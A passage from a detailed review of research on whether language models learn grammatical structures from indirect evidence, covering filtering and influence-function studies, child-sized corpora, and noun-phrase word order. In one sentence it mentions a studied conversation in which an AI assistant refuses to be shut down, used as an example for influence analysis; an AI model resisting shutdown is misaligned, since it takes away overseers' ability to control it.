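| "It's herself who …" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |
| "Ever", "any" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
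| "At least", "at most" in objects | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| "Ever", "any" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| "Herself" after a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| "Ever", "any" with negation | 76.9 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 |
| "Him" or "himself" across clauses | 77.4 | 77.9 | 61.7 | 16.2 |
| Subject with a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
| "She" or "herself" as subject | 94.0 | 94.4 | 82.7 | 11.7 |
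| Subject with a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| "These" + noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| "These" + adjective + noun | 86.3 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 5.8 |
| "There are" + quantifier | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 4.4 |
| Singular and plural nouns as subjects | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |

Removing the top sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every structure in all five models, by a median of about 12 points. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this. When the researchers removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs, accuracy was at most two points below the random condition for every structure except questions with "ever", where it was about ten points lower.

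The drop in accuracy was also specific to the structure whose top sentences were removed. Compared with the full-corpus models, removing a structure's own top sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another structure's top sentences lowered it by a median of 0.3 points, so the effect is not just from losing text that is good for training in general.

The size of the largest losses is harder to interpret. Accuracy ended below 50%, the level of guessing, on the five structures with the largest losses and on no others. For "It's herself who", nearly all of the 44-point loss lies below that level. On these five structures the models had come to favour the ungrammatical sentence, which forgetting alone would not explain. This is probably because the researchers removed the sentences that pushed most strongly towards one answer and left those that pushed towards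 the other. Such a selection might shift almost any weak preference, whether or not it concerns grammar. Running the same procedure on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical would show how much of the loss comes from the selection.

The full-corpus models had learned three of these five structures barely or not at all. Across all fifteen structures, the extra loss tended to be larger where the original accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.78). Dai and colleagues suggest that barely learned structures depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns.

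The results for the other ten structures are more reliable. Their median extra loss was about 9 points, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their advantage over guessing. So the top sentences help the models learn these structures, but the models could learn most of what they knew from the rest of the corpus.

"Only" is unusual because the models had seemed to know it well. Removing the top sentences cut accuracy from 82% to 42%, even though the training text still contained every sentence with "ever" after "only". The researchers see this as a sign that a model can score well on a test even when its knowledge is fragile.

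For five structures, the corpus had enough direct evidence that the researchers could also remove 60,000 direct sentences. This lowered accuracy less than removing the top indirect ones. With relative clauses in the subject, accuracy was 69.1% without the direct sentences and 64.2% without the top indirect ones. But the researchers chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high scores. For a fair comparison, they would have to remove the highest-scoring direct sentences.

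Dai and colleagues also departed from the filtering studies by scoring the sentences with models that had trained on the structure and leaving the direct evidence in place when they retrained. Their results therefore show what related sentences add for a model that has seen examples of the structure. A model without examples may depend more heavily on the same sentences, or on different ones. Misra and Mahowald found that removing related patterns usually had a larger effect when the "a beautiful five days" construction was also missing. Researchers could test this directly by tracing which sentences influence a model trained on filtered data, then retraining without them.

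### What the top sentences look like

The researchers also ranked all the training sentences together, including direct evidence. Direct evidence made up 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences for subjects with prepositional phrases and less than 19% for every other structure. The median across structures was 5.7%.

Most of the structures are too rare to fill a group of 60,000 sentences, so these shares don't show that direct examples are unimportant. Only about 2,200 sentences in the corpus have a word like "ever" after "only", and roughly a quarter of them were in the top 60,000, ten times as many as expected by chance. Direct examples are also more common near the top of the ranking. For "there are" with a quantifier, they made up 90% of the 100 highest-scoring sentences but only 15% of the top 60,000.

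One test of reflexive pronouns pairs sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" with the same sentence ending in "itself". "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was among the top indirect sentences for this test in all five models. The filter did not match it because it has no relative clause, but "themselves" agrees with "several" across an intervening phrase, much as it agrees with "a lot of patients" in the test.

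To measure such resemblances, the researchers split each filter into its structural conditions and scored each sentence by the fraction it met. The filter for this test requires that a word like "themselves" belong to a verb with a subject, and that the subject contain a relative clause. The ESPN sentence meets only the first condition, so it scores one half. For all eleven structures on which the measure could vary, the top sentences met more of the conditions than the matched random ones, by a median factor of 4.7. The measure was uninformative for the other four. For three of them, any sentence that met the structural condition was already direct evidence, and for the fourth, the only condition was that the sentence had a subject, which nearly every sentence has.

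This is good evidence that structural resemblance matters, but some of the indirect evidence is very close to what was removed. Several filters remove a structure only when it contains certain words. The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a noun because "products" was not on the filter's list. Most linguists would call it an ordinary example of the pattern. For such structures, the factor partly reflects how narrowly the researchers defined direct evidence.

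Related structures also shared more of their top sentences. Two structures from the same BLiMP category had 11.7% of these sentences in common on average, compared with 5.8% for two from different categories. Two random groups of this size would share about 2.5%, so even unrelated structures overlapped more than they would by chance. Grouping the structures by overlap alone recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one structure: determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement, and the use of words like "herself".

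The exceptions suggest that the overlap partly reflects the wording of the tests. The two structures with quantifiers shared only 5.0% of their top sentences, while "herself" after a relative clause and verb agreement after a relative clause shared 14.1%. The latter two involve different rules, but the test sentences for both contain relative clauses.

BLiMP builds its sentences from templates with a limited vocabulary, and Dai and colleagues used pairs from the same templates both to score training sentences and to test the model. A training sentence could therefore rank highly because it affects how the model treats a particular template. The researchers acknowledge that, for poorly learned structures, removing the top-ranked sentences may only shift the model's preferences about the templates. Repeating the final test on naturally occurring sentences would help settle this.

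Any direct evidence that the filters missed is also a problem, because the ranking would move it towards the top. The researchers did not check a sample of the top sentences by hand. Sindlinger and colleagues checked their own filter for sentences like "There are few cars" and found that it caught 78% of the real examples. If the filter that Dai and colleagues used for this structure did no better, and the examples it missed ranked as highly as those it caught, about 2,500 of the 60,000 "indirect" sentences would be direct. Those sentences would make up only 4% of the group but could account for a larger share of the loss.

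### Whether the method finds evidence that is known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on test pairs for which they already knew, in part, which training sentences mattered. Only the full-corpus model passed these pairs, so the deleted sentences had evidently made the difference. For each pair, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the removed structure.

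With 5.6 billion tokens of training text and a close relative of EK-FAC, the share was 86% for "There are few cars", about 50% for words like "ever" and for questions like "Which girls ran?", and 30% for "The boy hurt himself". Without the Hessian to correct for curvature, all four shares were lower, and the share for "himself" was only 12%. The Hessian is therefore worth using, but even with it the method can miss sentences that a simple search for the word would find.

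Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the test. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". The researchers found that scoring sentences by their influence on the grammatical version alone worked much less well than using the difference between the two versions, both for "himself" and for words like "ever". This supports Dai and colleagues' decision to base their loss on the margin. The results justify more confidence in what a large group of top-scoring sentences has in common than in any single sentence.

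### Whether the findings carry over to larger models

Sindlinger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that size can change a conclusion about grammar. They repeated their deletions with four amounts of text, using models with 125 million parameters for the three smaller amounts and 356 million for the largest. The table gives accuracy with the full corpus and then with the filtered corpus.

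| Training tokens | "There are few cars" | Words like "ever" | "The boy hurt himself" | "Which girls ran?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 91.7 → 68.5 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 58.1 → 61.7 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
| 130 million | 97.1 → 87.5 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 98.1 → 93.4 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 98.1 → 91.3 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 75.0 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

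Deleting every sentence with a word like "himself" from the training data did not seem to reduce accuracy when the model was trained on 68 million tokens, but it lowered accuracy by 44 points at 1.3 billion. The smallest model had barely learned the pattern, so it probably had little accuracy to lose. The drop in accuracy on sentences like "There are few cars" shrank with more training data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a small change in accuracy in a small model clearly does not guarantee a small change in a larger one.

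Studies of training data in general are more encouraging. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of different sizes on ten different training sets. The sets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computing power. The agreement was weaker for 40-million-parameter models on two tests of question answering. Dai and colleagues cite this study as a reason to think their method may work at larger scale. But the study measured average prediction loss on training sets that differed in their whole source or in how they were selected, and deleting 2.5% of one corpus and testing a point of grammar is a much finer comparison.

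Training settings can also matter. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly increasing the learning rate, the size of each training step, could reverse which of two training sets was better for a model with 125 million parameters. When they used a very low learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 training sets closely matched that of a carefully tuned model with a billion parameters. Dai and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and did not test whether another would change their results. The risk is smaller in their case, because a corpus that has lost 2.5% of its sentences probably needs much the same settings as before.

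Larger models may also learn from different sentences than smaller ones do. Grosse and colleagues compared the training texts that most influenced models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the smaller model's top texts shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but had little to do with its subject. The larger model's top texts shared few words with it but had related themes, such as a struggle to survive. If grammar follows the same trend, a larger model's top sentences would resemble the test sentences less in vocabulary and perhaps more in structure. However, Grosse and colleagues did not study grammar. Also, for a simple fact about how inflation is measured, the top texts for both models contained the relevant keywords.

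Two other results show that findings about syntax in small models may not apply to other models. Models that generate a sentence's grammatical tree along with its words had shown promise in generalising syntactic patterns. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, found that at a billion parameters the best of them no longer had a clear advantage over an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. The small models in *Unpacking Let Alone* showed no grasp of what "let alone" means, but *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), which tested 36 models of various sizes on "let alone" and similar phrases, concludes that language models do learn such meanings.

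Repeating Dai and colleagues' whole experiment with larger models would take a lot of computing time. Training their 275 small models took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors, but computing the scores took only about 190 hours on less powerful ones. Researchers could therefore score the sentences with a much larger model and retrain it for only two or three well-learned structures.

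## Whether a child's amount of language is enough

The models described so far trained on between two million and several billion tokens, so it is hard to tell which of their results apply to a child. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what children may have heard by the age of five, and tested them on four pieces of grammar that linguists often cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. With only 10 million words and no direct evidence for them, their transformers scored above chance on all four. But they scored far below older children on yes/no questions and reflexives (words like "herself"), and a 5-gram model matched or beat them on two of the four.

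### How much language a child hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the lower limit on the words a child hears at about 100,000 a month, for children who hear little language, and the upper limit at about a million, or 6 to 60 million words over five years. Frank extrapolated both limits from samples. Yang and colleagues cite two other estimates within this range, 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million. Yang and colleagues used 10, 30 and 50 million words as low, middle and high values, and added a corpus of 100 million words to represent early adolescence.

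Transcripts of what individual children hear are much smaller. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. The largest of its 20 family datasets had about 725,000 tokens, less than a child at Frank's upper limit hears in a month. GPT-2 models trained on one family's transcripts got 55% of the pairs right on average in a simple grammar test, and models trained on all 20 families' transcripts, a total of 2.8 million tokens, got 67% right.

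To reach 10 million words and more, Yang and colleagues combined conversations with children, other conversations, film subtitles, stories, books and simplified Wikipedia articles. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora is speech, if subtitles count as speech. But conversations with children fall from 40% of the smallest corpus to 18% of the 50-million-word one, while subtitles rise from 20% to 40%. Differences between models trained on these two corpora may therefore come from the kind of text as well as the amount.

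### Four structures that children learn early

The table gives one pair for each structure, with children's accuracy at two ages where earlier studies had measured it.

| Structure | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
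| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | no figures by age | adult-like judgments by 3 years 11 months |

English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to kiss?", where "who" is the object of "kiss". They can't do so in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing and leaves a gap between "want" and "to". No one tells children this, and they can't hear the gap. Yet before they turn four, children judge such sentences much as adults do, although some still make mistakes in their own speech.

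The benchmark has nine tests of 500 pairs each: three for questions, three for islands, two for reflexives and one for "wanna". Yang and colleagues built the pairs from templates, using words that are common both in their child-like text and in Wikipedia. A model passes a pair if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, a measure that allows for differences in length.

### Removing direct evidence and putting it back

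The filter for yes/no questions deleted every one whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" These made up 0.22% of sentences. Together with the filter for reflexives, this removed about 4,000 of the 1.4 million sentences in the smallest corpus. For islands and "wanna", the researchers found no direct evidence to remove. They trained three transformers on each corpus, and the table gives the average accuracy of the three.

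| Structure | 10 million words, filtered | 10 million, full | 50 million, filtered | 50 million, full | 100 million, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. The largest differences were for "wanna", where the filtered models scored 10 to 13 points higher even though the filter had not targeted evidence about "wanna". These differences roughly show how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to direct evidence. At 10 million words, the three full-corpus models differed only in their random seeds, yet their scores on "wanna" had a standard deviation of 11 points. The changes of three points or less on questions and reflexives are therefore too small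 to interpret.

Chance variation between training runs is a simpler explanation for the better scores on "wanna" after filtering than the one Yang and colleagues suggest. They suggest that filtering deleted many ordinary questions, so that questions with "wanna" became a larger share of the rest. But that increase would be small. If a tenth of the sentences in the corpus are questions, deleting 0.22% of all sentences removes at most about 2% of the questions and raises the share of "wanna" questions by a similar proportion. Their explanation also doesn't account for the LSTMs, whose scores on "wanna" fell after filtering.

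Their statistical model does show reliable effects of filtering on some structures, but its margins of error are probably too narrow. The 148,500 answers it analyses for each type of network come from only 33 trained models. Errors from the same model tend to be correlated, and the analysis accounts for this only partly, by giving models that share a random seed a common adjustment.

Deleting the direct evidence for yes/no questions had little effect because the full-corpus models had hardly learned the rule, even with thousands of examples. The same applies to the tests that Patil and colleagues' full-corpus models failed.

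### What word counts can achieve

Yang and colleagues conclude from the filtered models' scores that transformers can extract phrase-based regularities from indirect evidence alone. They also trained 5-gram models, which can't represent phrases, on the same filtered text. If a 5-gram model scores as well as a transformer, the transformer's score is no evidence that it has learned anything about structure.

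| Structure | 10 million words, transformer | 10 million, 5-gram | 50 million, transformer | 50 million, 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 58.3 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 60.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 45.3 | 65.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 77.4 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

On questions, the 5-gram model did better than the transformers at every size. These scores give no evidence that the transformers had learned to move the main clause's auxiliary. On "wanna", the 5-gram model and the transformers did equally well at 10 million words, and the transformers did better only with more text.

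A model can easily pass the "wanna" pairs for the wrong reason because the two sentences differ only in their first word. A 5-gram model's training data almost certainly doesn't contain "when do you wanna laugh", so its choice depends mostly on whether questions more often begin with words like "when does" or "who does". Small changes in these counts can decide many pairs at once. At 50 million words, the 5-gram model passed 74.6% of the pairs when trained on the filtered corpus and 5.8% on the full one, although the two corpora were nearly identical.

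*Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?* (Noh and Song, 2026) tested the same rule differently, comparing "wanna" where the question word is the object of the second verb with "wanna" where it is the subject. The 24 models it tested from the 2024 BabyLM challenge showed modest sensitivity to the rule, and only those trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides captured it. Standard models, including GPT-2, were nearly perfect. But in Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 passed only 43.6% of the pairs, which they attribute to how rare "wanna" is in written text. If rarity were the whole explanation, GPT-2 should have struggled in both studies, so the design of the pairs probably matters too.

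The average for islands combines three tests with very different results. With 10 million filtered words, transformers passed 94% of pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" The 5-gram model passed 77% of these, perhaps because "that" is much more common than "whether". On pairs with sentences like "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", transformers passed 73% and the 5-gram model 72%. In the third test, transformers usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence in pairs like "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" and "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" They passed only 37% of these with 10 million words and 42% with 50 million.

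With 50 million words, the transformers were 9 to 14 points ahead of the 5-gram model on each of the three island tests, so they had learned something that short word sequences don't provide. It is less clear whether they had learned the island constraints. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on BabyLM-sized corpora partly acquire filler-gap dependencies but often fail to capture the constraints. Yang and colleagues say that this study used a stricter test and that its models failed on two kinds of island that their own transformers handled well.

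On reflexives, the filtered transformers improved from 52.8% to 65.1%, while the 5-gram model stayed below 50%. This appears to be the best evidence of structural learning, but most of the improvement came from one of the two tests, where the transformers' score rose from 61% to 80%. That test includes pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the correct noun is also the one closest to the reflexive, so a model could pass them by matching the reflexive to the nearest noun.

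That shortcut fails in two of the other test's four templates, which produce sentences such as "The girl said that the man who met the woman likes himself". It works in the other two, which produce sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". A model that always chose the nearest noun would therefore pass about half the pairs. The filtered transformers passed 50% of them at 50 million words, and the full-corpus models passed 55% at 100 million. These results fit a rule based on word order at least as well as one based on phrases. They also show that a model can beat a 5-gram baseline without following a structural rule.

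Word counts also explain much of what models learn from even smaller corpora. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from the others, and about 95% of this advantage came from words that had not occurred in the training text. A 5-gram model gave similar results for which homes' language helped to predict which others', with a correlation of 0.91. Scores on a grammar test varied little from child to child, so the models had mostly adapted to each home's vocabulary and common phrases.

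### Above chance and mastered

Yang and colleagues report that their filtered transformers scored significantly above chance on all four structures at 10 million words. The three tests of questions have 1,500 pairs in total, and a model that guessed would usually score within about 2.5 points of 50%, so a score of 55.7% is unlikely to be luck. But a significant score doesn't show that a model learned the rule, because the 5-gram model can't learn it and its 60.7% is significant by the same test.

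A simple calculation shows how far such scores are from mastery. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, a score of 55.7% means the model has learned the answer to 11% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The score for reflexives, 52.8%, corresponds to less than 6% learned, and the score for "wanna", 77.7%, corresponds to 55%. Real models don't divide pairs so neatly, but the formula shows why a score of 55% doesn't mean "just over half learned".

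Bazin and colleagues suggest that a score of about 90% counts as high performance, which is close to how often individual adults agree with the BLiMP answers. No model trained on 50 million words or fewer reached this level on any of the four structures as a whole. With the full 100 million words, transformers reached it only on "wanna". Yang and colleagues don't require perfect scores, since people make mistakes too, and they describe the models as having partly acquired these structures.

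Yes/no questions stand out because more text did not help. Transformers' accuracy fell slightly, from 55% with 10 million words of the full corpus to 52% with 100 million, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did better at every size, scoring between 59% and 61%. Yang and colleagues' scores therefore contradict their statement that child-like text was the better training material for questions. Wikipedia may have helped more because its sentences average 23 words, compared with seven or eight in the child-like corpora. Longer sentences have more room for embedded clauses, which earlier work on question formation identified as useful indirect evidence.

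The study reports a general advantage for child-like text, but this also depends heavily on "wanna", a word that hardly occurs in Wikipedia. Averaged over the other three structures, transformers trained on child-like text and those trained on Wikipedia scored within three points of each other at every size, and neither was consistently ahead.

#### A test that a large model can pass

Low scores could also mean that the pairs are faulty. To check this, Yang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, both sentences of each pair in random order and asked which was grammatical. It answered correctly on between 91.6% and 100% of the pairs, depending on which of the nine tests they came from. The small models' low scores are therefore not mainly due to faulty pairs.

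GPT-5.4's success is no evidence about withheld structures, because nobody withheld any from its training text. That text is so large that it would have included many questions with relative clauses in the subject, and very probably linguists' discussions of these rules. GPT-5.4 also answered an explicit question, whereas the researchers judged the small models by the probabilities they gave to the sentences. The original GPT-2 is a closer comparison, because it has the same design as the larger of the small transformers and took the same test. After training on 40 gigabytes of text, it passed 79% of the questions and 95% of the islands. So this design can do much better on both with more text, though 40 gigabytes is far more language than a child gets.

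### Adding biases to the learner

If children can learn from less language than models need, they may start with helpful biases. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases, each taken from earlier work, in transformers with 30 million parameters trained on 10 million words.

The weakest was training on strings of brackets before any English. In these strings, such as "( [ ] )", every opening bracket has a closing partner, and pairs can contain other pairs. The strings have no words or grammar rules, but to predict them a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. The researchers hoped this would prepare it for clauses inside clauses.

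The strongest was tree-guided attention. A parser first worked out the grammatical tree of every training sentence. Training then encouraged the model to attend to words close together in the tree, even when they are far apart in the sentence. This gives the model much more than a general preference for phrases, because the parser supplies an analysis of each sentence that a child would have to discover.

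The last was a fading memory limit. It follows Elissa Newport's proposal that young children's limited memory helps them by keeping their attention on nearby words. When the model decides how much attention to give an earlier word, it subtracts a penalty:

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × (number of positions back)

Here t counts passes through the training text. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 6 when t is 1, which cuts the word's weight relative to the current word to about 1/400 of what it would otherwise be. When t is 10, the penalty is 0.06 and makes almost no difference. The model therefore relies mostly on nearby words early in training, but this restriction has almost disappeared by the end.

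None of the biases helped on every test. Tree-guided attention raised scores the most on BLiMP and two other broad grammar tests, followed by the fading memory limit. On the four poverty-of-the-stimulus structures, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands. Training on brackets helped with islands when combined with the memory limit.

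Yang and colleagues infer that human efficiency in learning language requires something beyond the biases they tried. This is reasonable for these versions of the biases, but the experiment covers only one model size and one corpus size, and the researchers did not search for the best settings. The models with a memory limit also trained on stretches of 32 tokens instead of the 512 in their standard setup, so the memory limit may not be the only cause of their results. The experiment also does not show that whatever is missing is inborn.

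### Why the two curves do not line up

Yang and colleagues plot children's and models' scores on the same charts, with age converted into words heard. They use the charts to argue that children learn most of these structures from less language than models do, but warn that the tests differ too much for a direct quantitative comparison. This warning is important because both axes are uncertain.

The conversion from age to words could be off by a factor of ten. A model trained on 10 million words could match a child of ten months at Frank's upper rate, or one of eight years and four months at the lower rate. The models also made repeated passes over their text. Each point on a model's curve comes from a separate set of models trained on a different mix of sources, so the curve does not follow one learner over time.

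The scores also measure different things. Children in the studies had to produce sentences or act out what a sentence meant. In the experiment on questions, a child had to form the whole question aloud, which can go wrong in many ways, while a model only had to prefer one of two finished sentences. The younger children's 38% is therefore not below chance and does not mean that they knew less than a model that scored 55%. The older children, who got 80% right, consistently used the main-clause rule, so their errors may not concern the rule. Frank notes that tasks for children are usually simple and come with a lot of support, and most involve more than language, which makes it hard to give models an equivalent test.

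The comparison between children and models is most reliable where the gap is large and the direction of learning differs. On questions, children improve greatly between three and six, while the models' scores did not rise between 10 and 100 million words. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of children's input would not remove that difference. On reflexives, by contrast, Yang and colleagues say that models match four-year-olds at 10 million words because both are above chance. Their scores were 52.8% and 57.5% on different tasks, which is too little evidence to establish a match.

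*Filling in the Mechanisms* compares timing instead of scores. It measures how strongly a model's predictions shift towards a gap when researchers insert the internal signal of a filler, and counts values above 8 as strong. For questions like "What did the student read?", the effect was close to zero after one million tokens of training, about 3 after 10 million, and strong only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, when they would have heard 2 to 18 million words at Frank's rates.

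Taking snapshots during the model's first pass through its corpus avoids the problem of repeated passes. However, a snapshot taken after 10 million tokens is an early stage of a much longer training run. A model trained to completion on 10 million words might have a stronger representation, so the study may overstate how much text is needed. The study also compares an internal measure in a model with behaviour in infants, and nobody knows what value of that measure would correspond to an 18-month-old's sensitivity.

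Children and models may also differ in how much they gain from each further word. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as

odds ∝ ageᵏ

If k is 1, the odds double when a child's age doubles, which also roughly doubles the language the child has heard. The estimates of k for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent figure was about 1.

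Frank suggests that children learn more from each sentence as their memory and processing speed improve, and as the words they already know help them work out new ones. If grammar develops in the same way, a million words would teach a five-year-old more than a two-year-old, and the number of words a model needs to learn as much as a child does from one word would vary with the child's age. But the data concern vocabulary up to the age of three, and part of the acceleration in vocabulary growth may reflect children's growing ability to pronounce words they already understood.

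## Whether models treat withheld structures as people do

Studies have usually given children and models different tests, so similar scores don't necessarily mean that they learned the same thing. One line of research makes a fairer comparison by withholding the same evidence from people and models. Both see nouns with one modifier, such as "green cars" and "these cars", and then have to order two modifiers that they have not seen together.

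### Ordering modifiers that never appeared together

In "these two green cars", the adjective "green" combines with "cars" to describe a kind of thing, the numeral "two" counts things of that kind, and the demonstrative "these" points to the resulting group. A language can put each new word before or after the words already combined, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orders that keep each unit together, out of 24 possible orders of the four words. Linguists call these eight orders isomorphic or scope-homomorphic, but "nested" is a plainer word. For example, "cars green two these" is nested, but "cars these two green" is not, because "these two" separates "green" from "cars". *Cross-linguistic evidence for cognitive universals in the noun phrase* (Martin, Ratitamkul, Abels and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 80% of languages in one sample use a nested order, compared with the third that would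 do so if languages were spread evenly over the 24 orders.

In *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, Culbertson and Adger (2014) tested how people order two modifiers when they have seen no examples. They taught English-speaking adults a version of English in which modifiers follow the noun, using only phrases with one modifier, such as "car green" and "hat this". They then asked for translations of phrases like "this green car". A learner who kept the English order of modifiers would choose "car this green", while one who kept the English grouping, in which "green" combines with "car" before "this" does, would choose "car green this". Participants overwhelmingly chose "car green this".

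Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 104 students. Each student practised on 30 phrases with one modifier, then translated 30 phrases with two modifiers, mixed with 20 simpler ones. The students again preferred the nested order.

A participant could also produce "car green this" by reading "this green car" backwards, without grouping the words. *Experimental evidence for the influence of structure and meaning on linear order* (2020) argues that the original task may have encouraged a conscious strategy that happens to produce the nested order. In a more natural task, where participants described pictures in an invented language, they still preferred the nested order.

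#### The same gap in a model's training text

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, turned this design into a filtering experiment. They used a parser to search 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for nouns with at least two kinds of modifier (demonstrative, numeral or adjective) and found them in 148,367 of about six million sentences. They replaced each of these sentences with versions that kept one modifier per noun, so "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one version and "two dogs" in another. Several adjectives in a row counted as one modifier.

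The study trained five transformers at each of three sizes, from 52 million to 350 million parameters. The test had 150 phrases from real sentences, 50 for each pair of modifier types. Each phrase formed a minimal pair with a version that had the modifiers in the opposite order, such as "these two dogs" and "two these dogs".

The models preferred the correct order of modifiers in 76%, 73% and 70% of the pairs, from the smallest size to the largest, but the differences between sizes were not significant. The models therefore learned something about this order without seeing examples of it.

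The scores varied much more by type of modifier. Models passed 80% to 94% of the pairs that combined a demonstrative with a numeral, with an average margin of 1.5 to 2.1. A margin of 2.1 means the English order is about eight times as probable as the swapped one. The other two combinations together averaged 63% to 67%, with a margin of about 0.6, which makes the English order less than twice as probable.

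People show a different pattern. *Developmental evidence for sensitivity to hierarchical structure in the noun phrase* (Tal, Bartha and Culbertson, 2025) summarises a decade of experiments in which adults' word-order preference was strongest in phrases with a demonstrative and an adjective. Tal and colleagues also tested 90 English-speaking children aged five and six, using a language of small pictures in which a feather followed by the picture for "red" meant a red feather. The children learned phrases with one modifier, then chose between two orders for phrases with two modifiers.

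| Modifiers | Adults | Children aged 5–6 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative and adjective | strongest preference | clear preference | weakest preference |
| Demonstrative and numeral | in between | no reliable preference | strongest preference |
| Numeral and adjective | weakest preference | clear preference | in between |

According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical child chose the nested order about 85% of the time for demonstratives with adjectives and 81% for numerals with adjectives, but only 34% for demonstratives with numerals, which does not differ reliably from chance. The instructions may account for this last result. They explained the pointing pictures as "close" and "far", so the children may have treated them as adjectives. Adults who received these instructions also showed no preference for the nested order with demonstratives and numerals, but adults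 did prefer it when the researchers explained the pictures as "this" and "that".

The reversal of the adults' ranking is harder to explain away. One account of that ranking is that demonstratives and adjectives are furthest apart in how the words of the phrase combine, so swapping them, as in "green these cars", disrupts the phrase most. If the models' preference had the same source, this pair should have been their easiest case, but it was their hardest.

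#### What the models may have learned instead

Culbertson and Adger's experiment was designed to distinguish learners who copy the English order of modifiers from learners who nest them, so it used a case where the two orders differ. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's test of models also can't make this distinction, because all its modifiers come before the noun, where the only nested order is the English one. A model could pass by learning that demonstratives come early in a phrase and adjectives come late, without grouping any words together.

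The filtered text probably contained plenty of indirect evidence that "these" comes before other modifiers. The filter did not count words like "the" and "a" as modifiers, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the green car" stayed. "These" appears in many of the same places as "the", and a model that had learned this could put "these" first too. Evidence of this kind seems to have helped with "a beautiful five days". But it does not explain the models' ranking, because "the green car" should help with "these green cars" as much as "the two dogs" helps with "these two dogs".

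Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested a different source, the strength of association between a modifier m and a noun n. They measured it as

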